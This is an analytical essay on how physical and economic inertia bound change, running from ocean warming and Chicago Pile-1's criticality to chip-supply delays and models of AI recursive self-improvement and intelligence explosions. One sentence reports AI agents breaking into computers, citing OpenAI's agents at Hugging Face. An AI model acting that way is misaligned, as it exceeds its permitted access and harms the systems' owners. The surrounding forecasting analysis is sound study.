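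Human activity is warming the planet by about 0.027°C a year. The planet has already warmed by almost 1.4°C, so by the same study's figures it radiates about 1.5 watts per square metre more than it used to, and the deep ocean takes up about another watt. That leaves around half a watt for the upper layer, enough to warm it by about 0.07°C a year. The bound is loose, but it still lets us reject some stories without knowing anything about energy policy. For example, a novel in which the world warms by 5°C in a year would require a forcing of more than 36 watts per square metre. At Jeevanjee's figure of 3.6 watts for each doubling of carbon dioxide, this means about ten doublings, or a thousand times as much of the gas.

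Four conditions make this reasoning sound. Energy is conserved, so heat can't appear from nowhere. Scientists have measured how much heat the ocean can absorb, and they know the driving force. The physical laws involved will also be the same next year.

The bound gets much weaker if we know less. The Earth absorbs about 240 watts of sunlight per square metre, so someone who knew nothing about greenhouse gases could only say that the upper ocean would warm by at most 33°C a year, even if the planet stopped radiating heat altogether. Someone who knew the forcing was 3.1 watts per square metre but forgot the ocean would wrongly put the limit at about 10°C a year, because the air above each square metre weighs about ten tonnes and has little heat capacity. The bound also covers only heat from outside. When winds and currents change how much cold water reaches the surface, as in an El Niño, the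 average surface temperature can move by one or two tenths of a degree with no change in forcing.

### A reactor whose inertia can vanish

A nuclear reactor also obeys fixed laws, but its inertia depends on its state. Each uranium atom that splits releases two or three neutrons, and the multiplication factor, k, is the average number of them that split another atom. If k is 0.9, a single neutron starts a chain that dies out after about ten splits on average. If k is 0.999, the average is about a thousand. At 1 the reaction can sustain itself, and above 1 it grows.

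In late 1942 the physicist Enrico Fermi and his colleagues built the first self-sustaining nuclear reactor, Chicago Pile-1, at the University of Chicago. They stacked graphite and uranium in layers and measured the neutrons as they went. The table below shows some of the readings from *Experimental Production of a Divergent Chain Reaction* (Fermi, 1952). The last column is the square of the pile's effective radius, in centimetres, divided by the reading.

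| Layers | Neutron reading (counts per minute) | Radius squared ÷ reading |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 42 | 390 |
| 36 | 470 | 149 |
| 45 | 1,360 | 70 |
| 51 | 4,400 | 25 |
| 54 | 12,400 | 9.5 |
| 57 | grows without limit | – |

The readings rise steeply, with no obvious sign of where they will end. The last column falls steadily towards zero, and by extending it the team could predict that the pile would become self-sustaining at about the 56th layer. They could do this because they knew from theory what to plot.

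The team stopped adding layers to the reactor after layer 57. With all the neutron-absorbing cadmium strips out, the neutron multiplication factor, k, was about 1.0006, and the reaction rate doubled roughly every minute. On 2 December the reactor reached half a watt before the automatic safety rods shut it down. Ten days later the team ran it at 200 watts and went no higher because of the radiation outside the building.

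This growth was slow because a few neutrons come out late. Most appear almost immediately after an atom splits and, in a pile like this one, go on to split another atom about a thousandth of a second later. But some of the fragments release a neutron only when they decay. For uranium-235, *Prompt and Delayed Neutrons* puts the delayed share at 0.65%, and *Reactor Theory (Neutron Characteristics)* gives an average delay of 12.5 seconds. The average time from one generation to the next is then:

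0.9935 × 0.001 + 0.0065 × 12.5 ≈ 0.08 seconds

Fewer than one in 150 neutrons are late, but they make the average generation about eighty times longer. With k at 1.0006, each generation is 0.06% larger than the last, so the reaction should double in about a minute and a half, which is close to what Fermi measured. If every neutron had come out immediately, with the same k, the reaction would have doubled every 1.2 seconds and gone from half a watt to 100 megawatts in about 32 seconds, unless the pile had broken apart or changed with the heat first.

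The delay protects the operators only while the reaction needs the late neutrons. Once k passes about 1.0065, the immediate neutrons alone can sustain the chain, and the reactor is "prompt critical".

| k | What happens | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9994 | The reaction levels off | – |
| 1.0006 | It grows, but needs the delayed neutrons | about 1.5 minutes |
| 1.01 | It grows on immediate neutrons alone | about 0.2 seconds |

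From the second row to the third, k rises by less than 1%, but growth becomes more than 400 times as fast. In 1945, physicists at Los Alamos deliberately made a piece of uranium prompt critical for a moment, in an experiment nicknamed the Dragon. The reaction could produce 20 million watts and heat the fuel by 2°C every millisecond.

According to *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the official account of the bomb project, three physicists had measured the delay by May 1942, so Fermi's team did not have to discover it by accident. The physicists fired a particle beam at a target beside 106 pounds of uranium oxide, switched it off, and counted the neutrons that kept coming. They estimated that about 1% of all the neutrons arrived at least a hundredth of a second late. The report explains that designers could then keep a reactor easy to control by letting each control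 rod change k by only 0.002. An operator who pulled one rod out of a steady reactor would then stay well below the point where the delay stopped mattering.

### Yudkowsky's comparison with AI

In *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, Yudkowsky uses Chicago Pile-1 to show how a process that repeats the same step can still change abruptly. The pile's behavior depended on k, the average number of further fissions each fission causes. The reaction dies out when k is 0.9994 and grows when k is 1.0006, a difference of a few bricks or the position of one rod. Yudkowsky writes that if Fermi had assumed 57 layers would behave much like 56, students at the University of Chicago would have been in danger. He suggests similarly asking how many further improvements, on average, result from each improvement an AI system makes to itself.

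The comparison is a good answer to the argument that AI must respond slowly in future because it has responded slowly so far. Physicists who had only worked with small nuclear piles would have seen every reaction level off, and repeating the experiment would not have taught them what would happen at layer 57.

The example of Fermi's pile gives much less support to the claim that AI will take off in a day. Once k passed 1, the reaction would no longer level off, but its speed hardly changed at first. At one doubling a minute, the pile would have needed about 21 minutes to go from half a watt to a megawatt. That is continuous, exponential growth, much like the AI progress that Christiano expects. The abrupt change comes at prompt criticality, which Fermi's team avoided.

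Yudkowsky also admits that every split uranium atom is much like the last, whereas a programmer can't make the same improvement to the same code twice. Each new improvement may be harder to find. A reactor also slows down as it uses up its fuel, but Fermi could treat k as constant over half an hour. Nobody knows whether AI researchers can make the same assumption over even one generation of models. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) defines a comparable number for AI research, which stays above 1 only while each gain helps the next more than the rising difficulty hinders it.

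Readers of Yudkowsky's post objected that he had reversed the roles in his comparison with Fermi. Fermi used a precise theory to predict the layer at which the pile would become critical, and measurements confirmed his prediction. Yudkowsky had no such theory for AI, so in their view the story made a sudden change plausible but gave no reason to think it likely. One reader thought Hanson, with his numerical model of economic growth, was closer to Fermi's position. Another replied that Hanson had only drawn a rough line through a few historical events.

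*The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, turns this objection into a warning. It argues that the experiment was safe because Fermi understood it, and that nobody understands AI nearly as well. In its story, a man says that adding more bricks to the pile must be safe because every growing process reaches a limit. His opponent answers that a bullet's speed has a limit too. This is a fair criticism of vague appeals to inertia, which often show that growth must stop but not that it will stop soon enough.

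Even good theories can leave something out. In the 1954 Castle Bravo test, a hydrogen bomb exploded with three times the expected force because its designers had assumed that one form of lithium in the fuel would not take part in the reaction.

### Why a long safe record doesn't cover new technologies

We can sometimes limit a risk without understanding its cause, if people have been exposed to it for long enough. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, did this for natural disasters. *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. If asteroids, volcanoes and everything else in nature had a constant yearly chance μ of wiping us out, the chance of surviving t years would be:

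P = e^(−μt)

With a yearly extinction risk of 1 in 14,000, our ancestors would have had only about a one-in-a-million chance of lasting this long. With a risk of 1 in 87,000, they would have had about a 10% chance. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues therefore conclude that the natural risk is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000 and probably below 1 in 87,000. If we count from the origin of the genus *Homo* two million years ago, the second limit falls to 1 in 870,000.

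One objection is that only survivors can do this calculation. If humans take a long time to develop science, anyone who asks about extinction will see a long history behind them, however dangerous the world is. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested several models of this effect. If the world were very dangerous, the few species that became scientific would mostly have done so unusually early, so they would look back on a short past. In the simplest model, the correction at most roughly doubles the estimated limit. It becomes large only if science almost never develops early, which they find implausible. Their result also fits other evidence, such as the extinction rates of mammals and the 18 mass extinctions of the last 541 million years, about one every 30 million years.

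The method requires a long record and a risk that stays the same or falls. Neither condition holds for a new technology. People have survived 81 years with nuclear weapons, which by the same formula and 10% standard rules out only a yearly extinction risk above about 3%. ChatGPT appeared four years ago, and for a technology of that age the limit is about 44% a year. These figures are upper limits, not estimates of the risk. They show how little we can learn from having survived so far, even if AI in 2026 were no more dangerous than AI in 2022.

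Snyder-Beattie and colleagues make this limit explicit. They note that President Kennedy put the chance of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis at between one in three and one in two. Even if only one nuclear war in a thousand would end in extinction, the risk that year was more than four times their most cautious upper bound on annual natural risk. *Extinction of the human species* likewise counts weapons invented in the last century as a threat on top of the natural ones.

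The record of natural hazards still helps a little where new technology makes an old danger worse. Anyone who claims that a natural disease has a 1-in-1,000 chance of killing everyone this year must explain how modern life has made disease at least 14 times as dangerous as the most cautious limit from that record allows. Faster travel might have done so, but the claimed increase is specific enough to examine.

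### The energy system's supposed inertia

Energy is the technology that people most often describe as having inertia. *Energy Transitions* (2010), by the energy scholar Vaclav Smil, showed that coal took about sixty years, from 1840 to 1900, to rise from 5% to 50% of the world's energy, and that oil and natural gas later rose more slowly. *No quick switch to low-carbon energy* (2009), by Gert Jan Kramer and Martin Haigh, who worked at the oil company Shell, proposed two "laws". The first is that a new energy source grows about tenfold each decade until it supplies about 1% of the world's energy. The second is that its growth then slows and becomes closer to linear.

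The lifetime of equipment limits how fast a new technology can replace an old one only if owners wait for the equipment to wear out. If power stations last forty years and owners wait, they replace 2.5% of them each year and take twenty years to replace half. But owners can close a station early when a cheaper one would save them money, and new demand can go entirely to the new source.

Official forecasts for solar power show how badly such reasoning can go wrong. In 2009, the International Energy Agency, which advises governments, projected in its main scenario that the world would reach 244 gigawatts of solar capacity in 2030. The world passed that level in 2016. In 2024 alone, it installed about 600 gigawatts, more than twice the agency's projected total for 2030.

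Forecasts of cost were no better. *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (Rupert Way and three co-authors, 2022) collected 2,905 projections of how fast the cost of solar power would fall between 2010 and 2020. The average projected fall was 2.6% a year, and none was more than 6%. Costs actually fell by 15% a year. Over ten years, they would have fallen by 23% at the average projected rate and by 46% at 6% a year, but they fell by about 80%.

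Solar output grew about 25-fold in those ten years, much faster than Kramer and Haigh's first law predicted. It then roughly doubled between 2021 and 2024, around the time it began supplying more than 1% of the world's energy, when growth should have slowed under their second law. Their laws summarised how coal, oil, gas and nuclear power had grown. Solar panels are small, identical and quick to install, and nothing in physics required them to spread the way power stations did.

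Smil's own point has held up better. Even after all this growth, solar supplied only about 7% of the world's electricity in 2024 and a much smaller share of its energy. A technology can therefore grow extremely fast while the system it belongs to changes slowly. Some forecasters wrongly expected solar panels to stay expensive, but those who expected fossil fuels to still dominate in the 2020s were right.

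Forecasts have also been too high. In the early 1970s, official forecasts put the world's nuclear capacity in 2000 at several thousand gigawatts, but the actual figure was about 350. Past speed is some evidence about future speed, but for energy it has never justified a limit like the one the ocean places on how fast the planet can warm.

### The parts of AI that take time

AI depends on factories, power stations and buildings as well as software, so it has some inertia. The delays vary greatly from part to part. The last column of the table shows how many times longer the AI time horizon would become during each delay if it kept doubling every 3.6 months, as in METR's November 2026 update.

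| Part | Example of the delay | Growth of the time horizon meanwhile |
|---|---|---|
| Chip factory | 4.5 years from announcement to production | 33,000 times |
| Large gas turbine for a power station | 3 years from order to delivery | 1,000 times |
| Data centre | 122 days | 2.2 times |
| Training run | 100 days | 1.9 times |
| Copying a model | 13 minutes | none |

The trend may well end before the first two figures come true. They show how many doublings would fit into the time it takes to build new factories or power stations in response.

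The supply of advanced chips is the closest thing in AI to the climate bound. Chips can't be copied like files, so the world's stock can't grow faster than factories make them. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, announced its first factory in Arizona in May 2020 and began large-scale production there in late 2024. It can build faster in Taiwan, but a new factory still takes years. Suppose the world's stock is 100 units and factories can make 60 more in the next year. At the end of the year there will be at most 160, however capable AI becomes. We can therefore reject any scenario in which the stock grows tenfold within that year.

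The bound applies to the whole world, though, not to one company. A company with a tenth of the world's chips could get many more by renting or buying other people's. Factories that make phone processors can also switch to AI chips. Most importantly, the bound limits the number of chips but not how well people use them. To get ten times the effective compute in our example, developers would need algorithms about six times as efficient as today's.

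Growth can continue despite the delay. Several years ago, companies ordered the factories that will open in 2027, so new chips will keep arriving even if nobody orders another factory. But the delay rules out a sudden response. If AI research became fully automated tomorrow, the new systems could design better factories but would have to work with roughly the chips already on the way.

A scenario that includes many more chips should include the electricity to run them. If each chip needs two kilowatts, including cooling, five million new chips need ten gigawatts, about as much as ten large nuclear reactors produce. By 2025, buyers of large gas turbines faced waits of several years, and new transmission lines often take longer. These delays make it hard to add that much power in one place within a year, but a developer could still use existing power stations, pay another customer to use less,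 or spread the chips over many sites.

Large data centres often take two or more years to build. In 2024, Elon Musk's company xAI put 100,000 AI chips into a disused factory in Memphis and said it took 122 days. It used mobile gas turbines at first because the grid couldn't yet supply enough power. Treating the usual time as a physical limit would have been the same mistake the solar forecasters made. The usual time includes permits, negotiations and waiting for contractors, and a company that is willing to pay can avoid some of it.

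The largest models take a few months to train from scratch. A company whose chips are busy with a 100-day run can't finish ten such runs in the same period. This is a strong argument against a scenario in which an AI goes through ten complete generations of large models in a month, but a weaker one against a scenario with fewer or smaller runs. If a new algorithm needs a tenth of the computation, the 100-day run takes ten days. Developers can also keep improving a trained model without starting again, by training it further on particular kinds of task or giving it better tools.

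### Software

Copying an AI model can take only minutes. A model with a trillion parameters, the numbers it learns in training, takes up about a terabyte if each parameter needs one byte. A 10-gigabit-per-second connection can send that in about 13 minutes. The number of chips limits how many copies can run at once, but a company can replace a weaker model with a stronger one on all of its chips in a day.

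Better algorithms can spread just as quickly, and over time they matter as much as new factories. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power a language model needed to reach a given level of performance had been halving about every eight months. At that pace, algorithms would have made each existing chip about a hundred times as useful in the four and a half years that the Arizona factory took. If AI speeds up the search for better algorithms, it will do so on existing chips.

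The search takes time because researchers have to test their ideas. Suppose each test takes three days and its result determines what to test next. A laboratory can then do only about 120 tests in a row in a year, even if its AI systems think a thousand times faster than people. This limits the number of rounds, but the laboratory can run many tests side by side in each round if it has the chips. Better researchers can also learn more from each round or find a smaller test that takes three hours. Nobody has measured how much these improvements can speed up the search, so we can't calculate a maximum speed as we can for the upper ocean.

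The time it takes to build a factory can't settle the disagreement between Erdil and Kokotajlo, which is mainly about progress on a fixed stock of chips. It can't rule out Christiano's forecast for algorithms either. His scenario of billions of AI systems within four years is easier to check because they would all need chips and electricity, but four years is long enough to build new factories.

As in the reactor, a slow step sets the pace only while the process needs it. If each better AI requires a new training run on new chips, the slowest factories and power stations will limit the speed of progress. If AI systems can find improvements that work on existing chips and existing models, most of those delays will stop mattering, as the late neutrons do at prompt criticality. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, therefore treats the time each cycle of improvement takes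 as pivotal.

Delays also protect us from some dangers more than others. AI probably couldn't get enough metal, motors and factories to build a billion robots within a year. But it needs none of these to break into computers and use them, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face.

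## Whether automated AI research would keep accelerating

In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpassed the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design a better one. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.

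As Ord points out, the argument relies on this step repeating, with each machine designing a better successor. But a process can repeat without speeding up. Each machine might be only slightly better than the last, or take longer to design. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) object that an explosion may not follow if ideas become harder to find, or if research runs short of something AI can't supply.

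### A model of the feedback loop

Economists often describe research with a model that Charles Jones published in 1995. For AI software, it becomes:

growth rate of A = c × L^a ÷ A^b

A is the level of the software, measured by how much useful work it gets from a given stock of chips. L is the amount of research labour and c is a constant. The exponent a describes the returns to labour. If a is 0.6, doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by only about 50%, because some of them duplicate one another's work. The exponent b describes how fast ideas get harder to find. If b is 0.5, the same researchers make progress about 30% more slowly each time A doubles.

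With a fixed number of human researchers, progress slows down. If AI does all the research, doubling the software's efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so L grows in proportion to A. The growth rate is then proportional to A^(a − b), and progress accelerates if a is larger than b. The table shows what happens if the first doubling takes six months.

| | Each doubling, compared with the last | First ten doublings | Next ten |
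|---|---|---|---|
| a = 0.6, b = 0.5 | takes 93% as long | 3.7 years | 1.9 years |
| a = 0.5, b = 0.5 | takes as long | 5 years | 5 years |
| a = 0.4, b = 0.5 | takes 7% longer | 7 years | 13.9 years |

In the top row, the doublings get shorter so quickly that infinitely many would fit into about seven and a half years, or 15 times the length of the first doubling. No real system reaches infinity, and Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects AI to. Something the formula leaves out, such as a physical limit, would stop the process before then. The formula can still describe the early part well, as an exponential curve describes bacteria growing in a dish until they run out of food.

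Automation would also bring a large one-off increase in labour. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, estimate that OpenAI's chips could do the work of about 20 million researchers. They divide the roughly 10 trillion tokens, or pieces of text, the company can generate each day by the roughly 500,000 an AI uses to do a day's research. The true figure could be ten times higher or lower, and the estimate assumes that expert-level AI will cost no more to run than today's models.

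If the company had 2,000 researchers before, its labour would grow 10,000-fold. Even with *a* at 0.4, research would go about 40 times as fast. Each doubling would take 7% longer than the last, but the first twenty, a millionfold improvement, would take only about six months in total. So if *b* is larger than *a*, progress can't keep accelerating, but a burst could still compress years of progress into months. A real burst would probably be smaller, because this calculation ignores limits on computing power and assumes that *a* stays the same however much labour grows.

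The software might also run out of room to improve. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* estimates that, after full automation, efficiency could rise by a factor of a million to ten quadrillion before reaching its limits. Effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year, so this gain would equal 6 to 16 years of progress at the recent rate.

### Evidence on the returns to research

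Progress accelerates under full automation if a ÷ b is above 1. Forethought concluded in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that the ratio might be above 1, so feedback from AI researchers could overcome diminishing returns. Ho and Whitfill of Epoch AI examined the same question in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025). Chan and colleagues report that Ho and Whitfill's central estimates for three areas of AI research were between 1.2 and 1.9. The 90% intervals were 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7 and 1.1 to 3.2, so two of the three include values below 1, at which progress would slow down.

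Chan and colleagues average the three areas and get 1.40 for a and 1.01 for b. Each doubling then takes about 76% as long as the last. If the first takes 4.5 months, roughly the recent pace for improvements in training software, progress would be ten times as fast as it is today after about 17 months.

There are two reasons to be wary of the 17-month figure. First, the same formula has A reaching infinity at about month 19, so the tenfold speed-up comes just before the formula breaks down. Second, if a is 1.40, doubling the number of researchers makes progress more than two and a half times as fast. Jones's model assumes that a is at most 1, since extra researchers get in one another's way. If we lower a to 1 and keep the same ratio to b, the tenfold speed-up takes about 23 months. It takes longer because the speed of the acceleration depends on the difference between a and b, while their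 ratio determines whether progress accelerates at all.

The data also have serious problems. Ho and Whitfill counted researchers by the number of people who had published papers in a field, which misses anyone whose useful work appeared elsewhere. AI companies were also buying far more computing power during the same years, so some of the progress credited to researchers may have come from the extra chips, in which case a ÷ b is too high. But most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's initial training, which would make the ratio too low.

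Accounting for chips could reverse the conclusion. An automatic summary of Ho and Whitfill's post on the Effective Altruism Forum describes a calculation in which computing power makes up about two thirds of research input. This cuts the returns to labour by a factor of three, to below 1. If labour is a third of the input, a thousand times as many researchers using the same chips would make research only ten times as fast.

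Ho and Whitfill want to settle this with experiments, such as giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of computing power. In the subtitle of their post, they call the data and assumptions behind the debate "shakier than most people realize". On current evidence, a ÷ b could well be above or below 1.

### Why the length of each cycle matters

AI improves in rounds, although improvement is continuous in the growth formula. A company develops a better model, the model helps with research, and the research later produces another model. Ord studied what happens when each round takes a definite time, which he calls the generation time.

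Suppose an AI's score starts at 2 and is squared every three months. It rises to 4, 16, 256 and, after a year, 65,536. After two years it has 78 digits. Yet it never becomes infinite, because only a finite number of squarings fit into any period and each adds a finite amount.

Now suppose another AI gains only one point per round, but its first round takes three months and each later round takes half as long as the one before. The rounds take 3, 1.5, 0.75 months and so on, which add up to six months. Infinitely many rounds fit into those six months, so the score passes every finite number by the end of them.

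Ord calls growth "singular" if it would reach infinity by a finite date. He proves that this requires generation times to shrink so fast that their total is finite, and gains to add up without limit. Generation times of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 of a year and so on approach zero, but their total has no limit, so they shrink too slowly for singular growth, however large the gain per generation.

The score that is squared each round grows faster than exponentially but doesn't reach infinity in a finite time. Exponential growth has the same number of doublings every year, while the squared score has twice as many doublings in each round as in the one before. Economic models usually leave out this kind of growth, because in the standard formula anything faster than exponential reaches infinity in a finite time. Ord thinks this growth is the normal result once a model includes the time between generations.

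In practice there is probably a minimum generation time. In the top row of the earlier table, the fiftieth doubling takes only about six days, far less than a large training run. An AI can improve faster by rewriting the software tools around it, which can take seconds, but Ord expects the benefits to run out soon if the model itself stays the same.

Suppose each generation doubles an AI's capability, and automation cuts the generation time from a year to a month and no further. Growth speeds up during the change, then settles at twelve doublings a year, or about a 4,000-fold annual increase. Later, capability levels off as it approaches some limit. This curve has no vertical asymptote, but institutions that had adapted to one doubling a year would struggle badly. Ord himself warns that even a steady tenfold speed-up would bring many of the same dangers.

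His paper also gives reason not to infer an asymptote from accelerating growth in recent data. If capability grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, and the pattern continued, growth would keep speeding up but capability would never reach an asymptote. The choice of measure can also mislead. If a system fails once in 100 hours, then once in 1,000, and finally never, its time between failures has become infinite, but its reliability has only risen from about 99% per hour to 100%. METR's time horizon is a somewhat similar measure. An infinite horizon would mean perfect reliability on the kinds of task in the test, but the system might still be unable to do other things that people can.

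### Measuring each step of the loop

Cunningham and colleagues ask when AI could keep speeding up its own progress even if people, chips and other outside inputs stopped growing. They call this self-sustaining acceleration. They draw AI research as a diagram in which arrows connect each quantity to those it affects. Each arrow has an elasticity, the percentage change in the quantity it points to when the quantity it starts from rises by 1%.

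Suppose 1% more efficient algorithms make AI 2% more capable, and 1% more capable AI speeds up the discovery of new algorithms by 0.2%. The strength of this loop is 2 × 0.2, or 0.4. Existing algorithms also affect how easy it is to find better ones. If that direct effect is 0.5, the total is 0.9. A 1% improvement then raises the yearly gain by only 0.9%, so percentage growth slows. If the 0.2% were 0.3% instead, the total would be 1.1 and growth would accelerate. These totals match the cases of a = 0.4 and a = 0.6 in the growth model.

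Because the elasticities multiply, one weak step can stop the whole loop. Even a brilliant AI researcher won't improve the next model if the company can't test its ideas. But other loops can add to the total. For example, better AI brings in more revenue, which pays for more chips and data. Cunningham and colleagues leave these economic loops out of their estimate because the loops are slower.

The estimate uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which gaining one point takes roughly 15% more effective compute. Algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both been about tripling each year, so 15% more efficiency has taken about 15% more effort. The loop in which better AI speeds up AI research therefore sustains itself if each extra point on the index makes that research at least 15% more productive.

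Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. At that time there was little clear evidence that AI made engineers more productive. Anthropic staff later reported a fourfold gain from using Claude, or about 9% per point, compounded over the 16 points. A gain of 15% per point would have compounded to more than ninefold. Cunningham and colleagues think even fourfold is very likely too high, and conclude that the loops were not yet self-sustaining.

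This conclusion is sensitive to how fast algorithms have improved. Cunningham and colleagues list several estimates. The table applies their condition to three of them, assuming research effort triples each year.

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Gain in research productivity needed per ECI point |
|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 18% |
| 3 times | 15% |
| 10 times | 7% |

If algorithms improve tenfold each year, a fourfold productivity gain is already enough. A twofold gain, the top of the range in METR's survey of technical workers, works out at 4% per point and isn't enough in any row. Research effort may also have grown faster than threefold recently. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power going to internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. If effort did grow faster, the same progress took more of it, so returns are lower and the threshold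 is higher. It is a reasonable best guess that the acceleration is not yet self-sustaining, but the error could easily be larger than the gap between 9% and 15%.

The loops seem to be getting stronger. The 9% is an average over a period that began when AI was of little use to researchers, and Cunningham and colleagues think newer models add more per point than older ones did. The move from GPT-4 to GPT-5, for instance, helped researchers far more than the move from GPT-1 to GPT-2. Chan and colleagues think the gains from newer systems are probably approaching the threshold.

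### Acceleration in only some abilities

The core loop needs only the capabilities that help AI research. Cunningham and colleagues call these narrow, as opposed to the broad capabilities that matter to the rest of the economy. AI might keep getting better at optimising training code, which a computer can score within minutes, without improving nearly as fast at running a clinic. They think self-sustaining acceleration is more likely in narrow capabilities than in broad ones in the near term.

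The difference comes partly from how easily results can be checked. A computer can check code or a proof quickly, but testing an idea in biology may require a slow and expensive experiment. However, a narrow system might discover a general method, such as a way to learn from far fewer examples, that would make AI better at everything else.

Even progress in AI research could come in spurts. Suppose training a model costs $100 million, split evenly between two processes, and AI is good at improving only one of them. Making that process a hundred times cheaper saves nearly $50 million, but the next hundredfold improvement saves less than half a million. Some improvements also have a fixed limit. If a program already uses half of a chip's capacity, better code can at most double its speed. Researchers might see rapid progress for several months and wrongly expect it to continue for years.

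### Gain, difficulty and delay

Burtsev reaches nearly the same condition as Cunningham and colleagues with his counterpart to a reactor's k, which he calls a reproduction number:

reproduction number = closure × gain ÷ hardness

The gain is how much an improvement in AI could help further research. Closure is the share of that help that remains after testing, review and the other steps between an idea and the next model. Hardness is how quickly further progress becomes more difficult. The threshold is 1, as it is for k.

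The number can rise and then fall. In one of Burtsev's scenarios, the gain is 3, half of it gets through to the next model, and the hardness is 2, so the number starts at 3 × 0.5 ÷ 2 = 0.75. When AI is a fifth of the way to the limit of its current methods, the share that gets through has risen to about 0.88 and hardness to 2.5, so the number is just above 1 and progress amplifies. Halfway to the limit, nearly all the gain gets through, but hardness has reached 4 and the number has fallen back to about 0.75. A new method could move the limit further away and start another period of amplification.

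| Gain | Years until AGI | Further years until superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24 | 72 |
| 0.5 | 21.4 | 52.8 |
| 3 | 12.9 | 11.8 |
| 6 | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| 15 | 4.5 | 0.5 |

These figures are illustrations rather than forecasts, because Burtsev set the 24 years to fit surveys of experts and had no measurements from which to choose the gains. The table does show that feedback can speed up progress a great deal without becoming self-amplifying. With a gain of 0.5, the reproduction number never reaches 1, yet superintelligence arrives about 22 years earlier than with no feedback. Stronger feedback also shortens the second interval much more than the first, so there could be very little time to prepare after an early AGI.

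In the simplest version of the model, more money and more researchers speed up progress without changing the reproduction number. Neither fast progress nor the acceleration METR measured at Anthropic is therefore enough to show that AI is amplifying itself. The delay before an improvement leads to better research limits how fast the improvement's effect can grow. If the reproduction number is 1.5 and the delay is six months, the effect can grow by at most half every six months, however large the laboratory. If a company shortened the delay to three months, the effect could grow by up to half every three months.

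Laboratories can also amplify one another's work. Suppose two companies each have a reproduction number of 0.7, and each passes on enough useful ideas to add 0.4 to the other's. Neither could sustain acceleration alone, but together they have a number of 1.1. An auditor who examined only one company would miss this.

### Computing power for experiments

AI researchers need computing power to test their ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used about 10% of its research computing power in 2024 for the final training of models, and the rest for experiments and for training that did not directly produce a released model.

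Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* examines a formula that economists use when two inputs can only partly replace each other. In such cases the formula's parameter ρ (rho) is negative, and the further it is below zero, the more a shortage of one input limits what the other can add. If the stock of chips is fixed and computing power and labour have equal weight, even unlimited labour can speed up research by a factor of at most 2^(−1/ρ).

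| ρ | Largest possible speed-up |
|---|---|
| −0.1 | about 1,000 times |
| −0.2 | 32 times |
| −0.5 | 4 times |
| −1 | 2 times |

Forethought estimates that research could speed up by a factor of at most about 30 if ρ is −0.2. At that speed, a year of today's research would take about 12 days. But ideas would keep getting harder to find. If b is 0.5, ten doublings of A would cancel a 32-fold speed-up, unless better software also reduces the compute that experiments need.

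Whether automated AI research would keep accelerating depends on how large the experiments have to be. If researchers can always learn what they need from small models of a fixed size, software that is ten times as efficient lets them run ten times as many tests on the same chips. But suppose a convincing test always takes 1% of the computing power of a full training run. A company with enough chips for ten full runs a year can then do at most 1,000 tests a year. Better algorithms get more out of each run and each test but don't increase the number of tests.

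Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 and fitted two versions of this kind of formula. Chan and colleagues interpret the results as ruling out a software-driven explosion if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. Nobody knows whether they have to, and Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive.

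Some evidence suggests that small tests are not enough. The transformer brings large gains in big training runs but fairly small gains in small ones, so a laboratory limited to small runs might have passed over it. But researchers already predict the performance of large models from much smaller ones, and AI could help them do this better.

AI research may also need large experiments less than past experience suggests. Companies expected to have more chips every year, so they looked for algorithms that would work well at larger scale. With a fixed stock of chips, they would have had reason to seek methods that make better use of small runs. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that automated researchers might seek such methods, which would allow rapid progress in a direction the historical data hardly cover.

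### Research tasks that resist automation

Research is also limited by the tasks AI can't yet do. If people still have to do 5% of the work, research can go at most 20 times as fast. This limit rises as AI improves. If the share of work that needs people halves every six months, the maximum speed-up doubles every six months. In a 2026 paper cited by Chan and colleagues, Davidson and three co-authors found that fast enough automation of both software and hardware research could in principle lead to explosive progress despite such bottlenecks.

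Evidence that the human share of AI research is shrinking comes mainly from AI companies. By Anthropic's own measure, AI completed 26% of the company's AI research and development with only high-level human supervision in August 2026, up from 1% in March. Anthropic also compared AI with human researchers at choosing what to do next in a project. Claude Mythos Preview made the better choice 64% of the time in April, up from 50% for models released in 2025. This matters because people who doubt full automation often expect that judging which experiments to run will be one of the last things AI learns.

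Other results give less support to the idea of a rapid explosion. Chan and colleagues report that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced people can complete in hours or days. Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress* predicts that AI will become reliable at many more tasks, but that software work will stay largely subject to the same constraints.

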